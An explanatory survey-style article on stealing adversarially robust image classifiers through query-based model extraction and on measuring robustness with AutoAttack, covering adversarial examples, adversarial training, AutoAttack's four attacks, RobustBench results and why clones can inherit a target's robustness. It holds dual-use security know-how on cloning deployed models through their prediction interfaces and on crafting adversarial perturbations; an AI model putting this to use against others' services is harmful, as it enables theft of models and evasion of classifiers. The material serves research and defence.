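# Stealing adversarial robustness through model extraction, and measuring it with AutoAttack

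## Robust classifiers and model theft by query

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, often with a probability for each class. Companies commonly keep these models on their own servers and sell access to them. The customer sends an image and gets an answer, but never sees the network. Anyone with that access can collect enough answers to train a second model that behaves much like the first. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. The model on the server is the target model, and the copy is the clone.

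Some owners do extra work to make their models robust, meaning that the models still classify an image correctly after an attacker has altered it slightly to fool them. A clone can match the target model on ordinary images and still lack this robustness, so the two have to be tested separately.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified picture to a chosen wrong class. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a human, but AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole series of them "ostrich". The search succeeded on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about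 half of them correctly classified, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. A fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to the way a network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so shifts too faint to notice can add up to a large change in the sum. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the problem affects most convolutional networks, the type that dominates research on stolen robustness.

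To study the problem, researchers fix how much the attacker may change. Around an original image x they draw the set

$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } i\}.$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, usually 8/255 for small colour images. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to change by at most 8. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The set is therefore a box centred on x, with one dimension for each colour value of each pixel.

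A model is robust at x if it gives the correct class everywhere in the box. Nobody can check every point of a box in 3,072 dimensions, so evaluators attack the model and report its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy, so the field has largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

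An image fails this test if the model misclassifies the original, or if the model classifies the original correctly but its decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes, cuts through the box. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that formula:

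$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the image in the box on which the current model has the highest loss. The owner chooses parameters that keep even this worst loss low, which is the outer minimization. Because the model changes as it learns, the training program has to recompute the adversarial images throughout training.

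For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the box and asks, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the loss. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction and pulls back anything that has left the box:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where Π stands for the pulling back. On the 0-to-255 scale, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Take a pixel value that was 100 in the original and that the random start has moved to 105. If the gradient there is positive, the first step takes it to 107. A second positive gradient takes it to 109, which is outside the permitted range, so the projection puts it back to 108. With a negative gradient at the start it would have gone to 103 instead. All the other pixel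 values move at the same time. After the seventh step the program computes the loss on the altered image, still with the original's correct label, and updates the network.

A faster attack in the inner loop is not enough. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained against a single large gradient step, which cut the error rate on handwritten digits perturbed this way from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way learned to handle only the one-step images and had no resistance to PGD. To test whether PGD itself is strong enough, they restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This supports their conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though they noted that it cannot rule out rare points with much higher loss.

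Adversarial training gives only partial protection and lowers accuracy on clean images. A wide network with ordinary training reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained version reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this price into something the owner can set. Their variant, TRADES, minimises

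$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big],$$

where f(x) is the model's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the output on a clean image and the output on its worst neighbour, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ sets the balance. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues measured:

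| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase buys 18 points of robust accuracy for about 4 points of clean accuracy. The second buys 6 for about 5.

Some of this conflict can come from the data rather than the training method. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which points lie on a line and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly can be fooled at every point, because an attacker can always move the point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right only half the time, but no attacker can change its answer.

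### Copying a model through its answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a query interface does little to protect a model from theft. For a simple model such as logistic regression, each returned probability gives an equation in the unknown parameters, and with enough queries an attacker can solve for all of them. They used 650 queries over 70 seconds to recover a digit classifier that they had placed on Amazon's service.

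A thief stealing a deep image classifier usually trains a clone instead of solving for the parameters. The thief sends images to the target, records its answers, and trains the clone to give the same answers. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses this as the standard setting. In the simplest version, the thief makes all the queries before training. Other versions alternate between querying and training, and use the partly trained clone to choose or construct the next batch of images.

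The query budget is the number of images the thief sends to the target model. It matters because services charge per query and may notice unusual traffic. The thief often sends proxy images, which are pictures they already have that resemble the target's training data, though some attacks generate synthetic images instead. Other attacks infer a model's internals from the hardware's power consumption or timing, but these require access that ordinary customers do not have.

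How much each query reveals depends on what the service returns. A hard label is only the top class, such as "cat". A soft label is the full list of class probabilities or scores, such as 60% cat, 35% dog and the rest spread over eight other classes. From this soft label, the thief can infer that the image lies fairly close to the border between cat and dog, which can't be inferred from the hard label. *DivQAT* (2025), which proposes a defence against extraction, also notes that hard labels omit information about the model's confidence.

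Withholding the probabilities makes a model harder to steal but does not prevent theft. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still matched several types of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Those models were far smaller than today's image classifiers, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how many more queries an attack on a modern classifier would need.

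### Accuracy, agreement and robustness

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two goals a thief can have when cloning a model. The first is accuracy, the probability that the clone gives the true label. The second is agreement, which they call fidelity, the probability that the clone gives the same label as the target, whether or not that label is correct. Accuracy suits a thief who wants a working classifier without paying to develop it, while agreement suits one who wants to practise attacks on the clone before using them against the original.

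A clone's accuracy and its agreement with the target conflict as soon as the target makes mistakes. If the target is right on 85% of test images, a clone that always agrees with it copies its errors and is also right on 85%, so a clone that is right on 90% must disagree with the target on at least 5% of the images. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, for some networks, the number of queries needed to match the target on every possible input grows exponentially with the width of the network.

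Neither measure, computed on ordinary test images, is enough to tell whether a clone is robust. A clone and target that gave the same label at every point of every box B(x, ε) would have identical robust accuracy. But agreement on the test images covers only the centres of the boxes. Inside a box, the clone's decision boundary can be much closer to the test image than the target's is.

*Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, which Li, Xu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, therefore proposed robustness extraction as a third goal. The thief wants a clone whose clean and robust accuracy are both close to the target's, using a limited number of queries. The thief does not know the target's architecture or training method, or even that the owner used adversarial training. The thief does have a modest set of images from the same subject area and,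 to save effort, a public network pre-trained on other images.

Li and colleagues' contribution in 2023 was to make the clone's robustness an explicit aim of the attack and to design the queries around it. They describe their work as the first study of how to extract a robust model, a claim that needs qualifying because *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) had already examined whether adversarial training makes a model easier or harder to extract.

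Owners of classifiers for face recognition, malware detection or autonomous driving want robustness because people have reasons to look for inputs that defeat these systems. A thief may want to steal a robust model because, as Li and colleagues point out, training one usually takes much more computation and data than training an ordinary model.

### The usual test bed

Two image collections recur throughout this research. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but divides them into 100 classes, which leaves only 600 per class and makes classification considerably harder.

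Experiments also use only a few networks. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. WideResNet keeps the shortcuts but makes each layer several times wider, and Mądry and colleagues found that such extra capacity helps a network become robust. MobileNet is a compact design for phones, and VGG is an older design that stacks convolutional layers without shortcuts. Experimenters often give the clone a different network from the target's, because a real thief would seldom know which network the owner chose.

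Extraction research in general also concentrates on images. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attack image classifiers, and so few address each other kind of model that the researchers draw no general conclusions about how to evaluate them. Research on stolen robustness is even narrower, since almost all the measurements come from classifiers of small images. These measurements are therefore weak evidence about large photographs and even weaker evidence about language models.

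## How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

Researchers who train a clone have all its parameters, so they can use as strong an attack as they like and count the images the clone still classifies correctly. The same network can score 60% against one attack and 10% against another, so comparing a clone with its target model requires a strong attack that is fixed in advance. Since 2020 most researchers have used AutoAttack for this. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard.

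### Why every attack gives an upper bound

An attack searches the box B(x, ε) around an image x for one point where the model is wrong. If it finds one, the model is certainly not robust at x. If it finds none, either no such point exists or the attack missed it. The error can therefore go in only one direction. Writing A(x) for the altered image that the attack returns,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{for all } x'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)\big]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

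The robust accuracy an evaluator measures is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Adding attacks can lower the measured value, but never below the true one.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that computing true robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. For some specially trained networks, though, researchers can prove a lower bound. RobustBench lists a five-layer network that is provably robust on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images and has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. The true value lies between the two, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so this result is weak evidence of how close AutoAttack's estimate is to the true value for more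 accurate models.

### How PGD evaluations misled the field

Before 2020, people who proposed a defence usually tested it with PGD and picked the step size and the number of steps themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the best step size varied a lot from model to model, so a poor choice could make a weak model look strong. Extra steps did not make up for a poor step size because the loss levelled off after a few steps, so a thousand steps of PGD may be hardly stronger than twenty. PGD also has no way to adjust when its search stalls. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still warns that such evaluations are very sensitive to the attack's settings.

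A deeper problem is gradient masking, in which the gradient at the current point does not lead towards a misclassified image, even though such images lie close by. Attacks that follow gradients, such as PGD, then fail to find these adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three forms: shattered gradients, which come from operations without a usable derivative; stochastic gradients, which change at random from one run to the next; and gradients that vanish or explode as they pass back through the network.

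*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an extreme case, a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The defence kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with full access to the model, but accuracy fell to 0.98% when the attackers replaced the compressor's gradients with those of a substitute network. The 78.84% figure could not be right, because a black-box version of PGD had already cut accuracy to 48.76%, and an attacker who knows more about the model should never do worse.

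Croce and Hein tested how common such mistakes were by re-evaluating 49 published models with AutoAttack. All but one scored lower than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. Adversarial training held up much better than most other defences. The network that Mądry and colleagues had released dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several defences that had been reported as more robust were clearly less so.

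### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, so the user has nothing to tune. Three of them use the model's gradients and take 100 steps per run, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs.

The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the usual cross-entropy loss. It works much like PGD but sets its own step size, starting at 2ε, the full width of the box. At a budget of 8/255, that is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with the steps of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used in training. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the early search more stable.

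APGD checks whether to halve its step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. If it halves the step size at each of the first three checks, the step size goes from 16 to 8, 4 and 2, so the attack first searches widely across the box and then closely around the best point.

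Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models on which PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. Such large steps make PGD resemble a random search, which unsurprisingly helps where the gradients are misleading.

A better step size does not help when the loss itself is the problem. The last layer of a network gives each class i a raw score z_i, called a logit, and the program converts the logits into probabilities:

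$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class y. If four classes have logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first is correct, it gets a probability of 86% and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 keeps the classes in the same order on every image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second class is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that networks normally use. The computer stores it as 0 and the probability of the correct class as 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack does not change the image.

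Croce and Hein found a published model in nearly this condition. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and APGD with cross-entropy reduced that only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

The second attack therefore runs APGD on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. It is "targeted", which here means that each run aims at one chosen wrong class t and has nothing to do with the target model of an extraction. The loss is

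$$L_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the second class as t, it equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0.5) = −2/4.5, or about −0.44. After multiplication by 100 it is −200/450, which is the same number. Adding a constant to all the logits makes no difference either, because both halves of the fraction contain only differences. The loss depends on x in exactly the same way in the original and the rescaled model, so its gradient cannot vanish through rescaling. It turns positive exactly when the wrong class overtakes the correct one.

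The denominator uses an average so that the loss can still change when an attack targets the third-ranked class. With z₍₃₎ alone, the numerator and denominator would be equal for that target, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did.

Targeted APGD makes one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. On one model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks in Croce and Hein's tests. On its worst model it was less than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while the other three each had a model on which they were at least 59 points behind.

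The third attack, targeted FAB (short for Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed box. At each step it treats the gap m = z_y − z_t as if it were a linear function of the pixel values. Under that approximation, the smallest equal shift of all values that closes the gap is

$$\frac{m}{\sum_i |\partial m/\partial x_i|}.$$

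If the gap is 2 and the sum of gradient sizes is 80, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the shift is 0.025, or about 6.4 on the 0-to-255 scale. FAB moves roughly that far, with some pull back towards the original image, and repeats the calculation at the new point. The distance to the estimated boundary replaces a step size. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds fits within the budget. FAB uses the logits directly, so rounding the probabilities cannot stop it. Croce and Hein include it because it often works when gradients are masked, though it still needs gradients of some kind.

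Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It picks a random square region of the image, shifts the colours inside it by the full budget, and keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to a misclassification. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the attack stops after 5,000 attempts. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it is the one that still works when a model's output varies so erratically that gradients are meaningless.

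### Combining the results

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly and gets image 10 wrong from the start. Suppose further that the attacks can break the following images:

| Attack | Images it can break | Robust accuracy if used alone | Images left after this stage | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
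| None | – | – | 1–9 | 90% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 4–9 | 60% |
| Targeted APGD | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 50% | 6–9 | 40% |
| Targeted FAB | 2, 4, 6 | 60% | 7–9 | 30% |
| Square Attack | 1, 7 | 70% | 8, 9 | 20% |

The combined robust accuracy is 20%, although no single attack lowers accuracy below 50%. The program runs the attacks in this order and tries each one only on the images that all earlier attacks have failed to break, which saves time and does not change the result.

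Real attacks overlap much more than these. Five of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested show the range of overlap. Bilateral adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training that needs less computation. The fourth model is trained with a different loss from the usual one. K-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the model's output discontinuous. All figures are percentages of test images.

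| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| Replaced training loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
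| K-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the first two models, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy, and Square Attack finds almost no further adversarial examples. On the fourth model, using only the first attack would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, though the model has no robustness. On the k-winners-take-all model, FAB finds no adversarial examples, and Square Attack causes most of the drop in accuracy.

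### RobustBench and its current standings

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models and ranks them. It accepts only models that always give the same output for the same image and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. AutoAttack is less reliable on models that break these rules. The ranking uses the best known estimate of robust accuracy, so if another attack does better than AutoAttack on a particular model, the lower score counts.

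The top-ranked model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million additional synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranks second because another attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

The lower part of the table is a better comparison for clones, which are usually small. The best ResNet-18 variant, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reaches 58.50%. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th at 44.04%. A WideResNet with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but scores 0.0% under attack, so any clone that scores 30 or 40% under attack has acquired robustness that ordinary training does not provide.

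### Redundancy and running cost

Half of AutoAttack seems unnecessary for models like those at the top of the leaderboard. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested different combinations of its attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against a robust WideResNet, the first attack succeeded on 28.6% of images and the first two together on 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square Attack didn't raise that figure, but made the whole run 4.4 times as long. The pattern was nearly the same for a small ResNet and a vision transformer.

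The fourth model relied on masked gradients, and Square Attack raised the success rate against it from 75.6% to 86.5%. The last two attacks are therefore best seen as a safeguard against unreliable gradients. An evaluator who already knows that a model's gradients are reliable can skip these attacks, but someone who has just trained a clone by an unfamiliar method doesn't know this, and without them the score could overstate the clone's robustness.

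AutoAttack has a longer "plus" version with additional untargeted attacks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the plus version raised attack success by only 0.08% and took more than five times as long.

The amount of computation also depends on the model, because images that the model still classifies correctly after each attack go through all four stages. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that a model with no robustness needed 192 passes per image, counting both forward and backward passes, while one with 67.8% robust accuracy needed 6,691. AutoAttack takes even longer on slow architectures. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) examined classifiers that first turn each image into the weights of a small network. AutoAttack took about 10 seconds per image for its first stage and 427 seconds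 for all four. At that rate, running all four stages on 10,000 test images one after another would take 49 days.

Faster attacks can produce nearly the same scores. An attack called BETA was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that AutoAttack's extra time did not improve the estimate. The attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct one. Combined with targeted APGD, it took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and produced slightly lower scores on all 29 models tested. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, the difference was 0.02 to 0.15 points.

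### What AutoAttack misses

The work of Xie and colleagues also suggests roughly how loose the upper bound is. They ran 17 attacks in sequence on the ten leading CIFAR-10 models. Nine models scored 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack, and the tenth, a system that mixes two networks, scored 0.99 points lower. Gaps of this size hardly matter when the differences under discussion are several points.

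It gets much larger when a defence contains an unusual component:

| CIFAR-10 model | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leading adversarially trained networks | 64.7–71.1% | 64.5–71.0% | 0.07–0.18 |
| MeanSparse on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| Neural ODE block on a robust network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| K-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |
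| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | 50.9 |

The three middle rows come from RobustBench. To compute gradients for MeanSparse, the attackers used a smooth approximation of an operation that gives poor gradients. For the neural ODE, a network whose layers solve a differential equation, they made adversarial images on the ordinary network underneath it and then used them on the full model. The attack on the k-winners-take-all model was just 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD.

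The last row is the clearest evidence that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers with a voting rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reproduced its AutoAttack score of 61.8% and then designed an attack for this model. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered robust accuracy to 54.0%. Attacking a version that averages the votes, then testing the resulting images on the real model, gave 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws gave 27.5%, and a different loss with more steps gave 11.3%. Taking the stronger of this attack and a second team's attack on each image gave 10.9%. These figures come from 100 test images, but a drop of 51 points is far too large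 to be sampling noise.

Such an attack is called adaptive because the attacker fits it to the defence. To check whether the original evaluation was strong enough, the same team also rebuilt the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial neighbour, and then ran that evaluation on the modified model. It found the neighbour in only 60% of cases.

Adaptive attacks can also underestimate robustness. In an early version of that report, a bug measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The perturbations grew to as much as ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its perturbations stay within the permitted size, so the researchers now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*,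 Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets among the common reasons why robustness tests give different results.

Other criticisms concern what AutoAttack measures, not how well it searches. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. It also cites earlier complaints that the altered images are easy to detect and that results vary with image resolution. There is evidence that AutoAttack's results are relevant to real attackers, even though it assumes full access to the model, which they rarely have. Djilani and colleagues found that ImageNet models built to withstand AutoAttack also resist black-box attacks better. One of the strongest black-box attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model and 2.17% of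 the time against an adversarially trained model from 2020.

Scionis and colleagues object to judging a model at a single budget, because two models' curves of robust accuracy against ε can cross, which changes their ranking. They also point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its score is from the worst case. They built alternative sets of attacks that estimate the whole curve and usually come closer than AutoAttack to the best result found by any attack in their pool. However, at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, AutoAttack was still ahead by an average of 0.2 points on 13 models not used to build the sets. Their attacks also all follow gradients, so they would not help with a model that masks its gradients.

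Their strongest evidence is that a network can resist one kind of change and still be vulnerable to another. The box allows a small shift in every pixel value, but an attacker might prefer to change a few values a lot. One CIFAR-10 network kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. The same network kept 9.1% when the limit was instead a total change of 12 across all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

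## Why copying a model's answers can copy its robustness

AutoAttack gives one robust accuracy for the target model and another for its clone. The largest possible gap between them depends on how often the models give different labels inside the boxes around the test images.

### Agreement on whole neighbourhoods

Let R_T and R_C be the true robust accuracies of target and clone. Let D be the probability that, for a random test image x, the two models disagree at some point of the box around it:

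$$D=\Pr\big[\,T(x')\neq C(x')\ \text{for some } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)\,\big].$$

Suppose that the target is robust at x and the clone is not. The target then gives the correct label everywhere in the box and the clone gives a wrong one somewhere, so the two disagree at that point and the image counts towards D. The same holds when only the clone is robust. Write D_T for the share of images on which only the target is robust, and D_C for the share on which only the clone is. No image belongs to both groups, so

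$$R_C=R_T-D_T+D_C,\qquad D_T+D_C\le D,$$

and therefore

$$R_T-D\ \le\ R_C\ \le\ R_T+D.$$

If the target's robust accuracy is 48% and D is 5%, the clone's robust accuracy must lie between 43% and 53%. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any pair of networks and any method of training the clone.

Agreement on clean images gives no such guarantee, because it puts no upper limit on D. It shows only that D is at least the share of clean images on which the models disagree. In distillation, someone openly trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) defines an "adversarial disagreement example" as an image on which teacher and student agree until a small change makes them disagree. D is the share of such images plus the share on which the models disagree before any change.

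A small D is enough for robustness to transfer, but it isn't necessary. A target with 48% robust accuracy is not robust on the other 52% of images, so a clone can disagree with it on those images without lowering its own robust accuracy.

An example with two input values shows how agreement on clean images can be misleading. Each image is a point (u, v) in a plane, and ε = 1, so its box is a square reaching one unit in each direction. The cats are at (−2, 0) and (−2, 4), and the dogs are at (2, 2) and (2, 6). The target's boundary is the vertical line u = 0, with cats on the left. This line is two units from every image, so it touches none of the squares and the target is robust on all four images.

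One clone has a zigzag boundary that runs from (−1.5, 0) to (1.5, 2), back to (−1.5, 4) and then to (1.5, 6). It labels all four images correctly, but each corner of the zigzag extends into a square. For example, the target labels the point (−1.2, 0) "cat" and the clone labels it "dog". The clone's robust accuracy is zero and D is 100%. Another clone has a straight, slightly tilted boundary from (−0.4, −1) to (0.4, 7). It differs from the target only in thin wedges outside all the squares, so D is zero and the clone is fully robust.

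The target's labels for the four images fit both clones equally well. A query at (−1.2, 0) would rule out the zigzag.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, drew a similar picture with real networks trained on random points in a plane. Every network classified all its training points correctly. The boundary of a student with a robust teacher cut through fewer squares than the boundary of an ordinarily trained network, and a student trained on altered points followed the teacher's boundary closely.

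### Clones with equal agreement and unequal robustness

Li and colleagues measured the same effect on CIFAR-10. Their target, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, scored 47.90% under AutoAttack on 5,000 test images. The clones were also ResNet-18s, all started from the same pre-trained network, and the thief built queries from another 5,000 images. The thief made the boundary images by altering ordinary ones until the clone assigned nearly equal probabilities to different classes. All figures were measured after the last training epoch, and the last column gives the smallest D consistent with the two robust accuracies.

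| Images used for queries | Labels | Agreement on clean images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Least possible D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Soft | 82.22% | 75.84% | 0.36% | 47.54% |
| Ordinary | Hard | 81.58% | 74.12% | 1.92% | 45.98% |
| Near the boundary | Hard | 82.34% | 71.50% | 29.12% | 18.78% |

The clones in the top and bottom rows agree with the target equally often on clean images, but their robust accuracies are almost 29 points apart. They were trained on different images and different labels. The middle row isolates the effect of the images. Changing them while keeping hard labels adds 27 points of robust accuracy.

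The clone in the top row had almost none of the target's robustness. It disagreed with the target somewhere in the box on at least 99% of the images where the target withstood AutoAttack. The boundary clone did so on at least 39% of them. Its true D is probably well above 18.78%, because it already disagrees with the target on 17.66% of clean images and must also disagree in many boxes where neither model is robust.

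Another clone, trained on adversarial images with hard labels, agreed with the target on only 60.48% of clean images but still scored 21.08%. So the clones that agreed with the target more often on clean images were not always more robust.

AutoAttack scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the values of D are estimates too. If AutoAttack overrates the target by some number of points, the least possible D can fall by the same number. If it overrates the clone, that minimum rises. For adversarially trained networks, such errors are usually too small to matter here. Li and colleagues' formula for robust accuracy oddly counts images whose label stays the same under attack, whether or not the label is correct. The bound still holds under that definition, because if the target's label is constant throughout a box and the clone matches it there, the clone's label is constant too.

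### What answers to ordinary images reveal

Soft labels on ordinary images sometimes transfer robustness, which counts against the obvious explanation that boundary images reveal the shape of the target's boundary and ordinary images don't. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, distilled one ResNet-18 into another using only clean CIFAR-10 training images. The teacher scored 41.5% and the student 30.4% under two of AutoAttack's attacks.

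To find out which part of the teacher's output mattered, they tampered with the ten class scores before training new students:

| Scores given to the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top score kept, the other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's errors corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Teacher's score values, assigned to classes in an ordinary network's order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

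The three highest scores gave the student almost 80% of the robustness it could acquire, and the top seven gave it 99%. So besides a robust teacher's confidence, the student needs information about which other classes the teacher rates as likely for each image.

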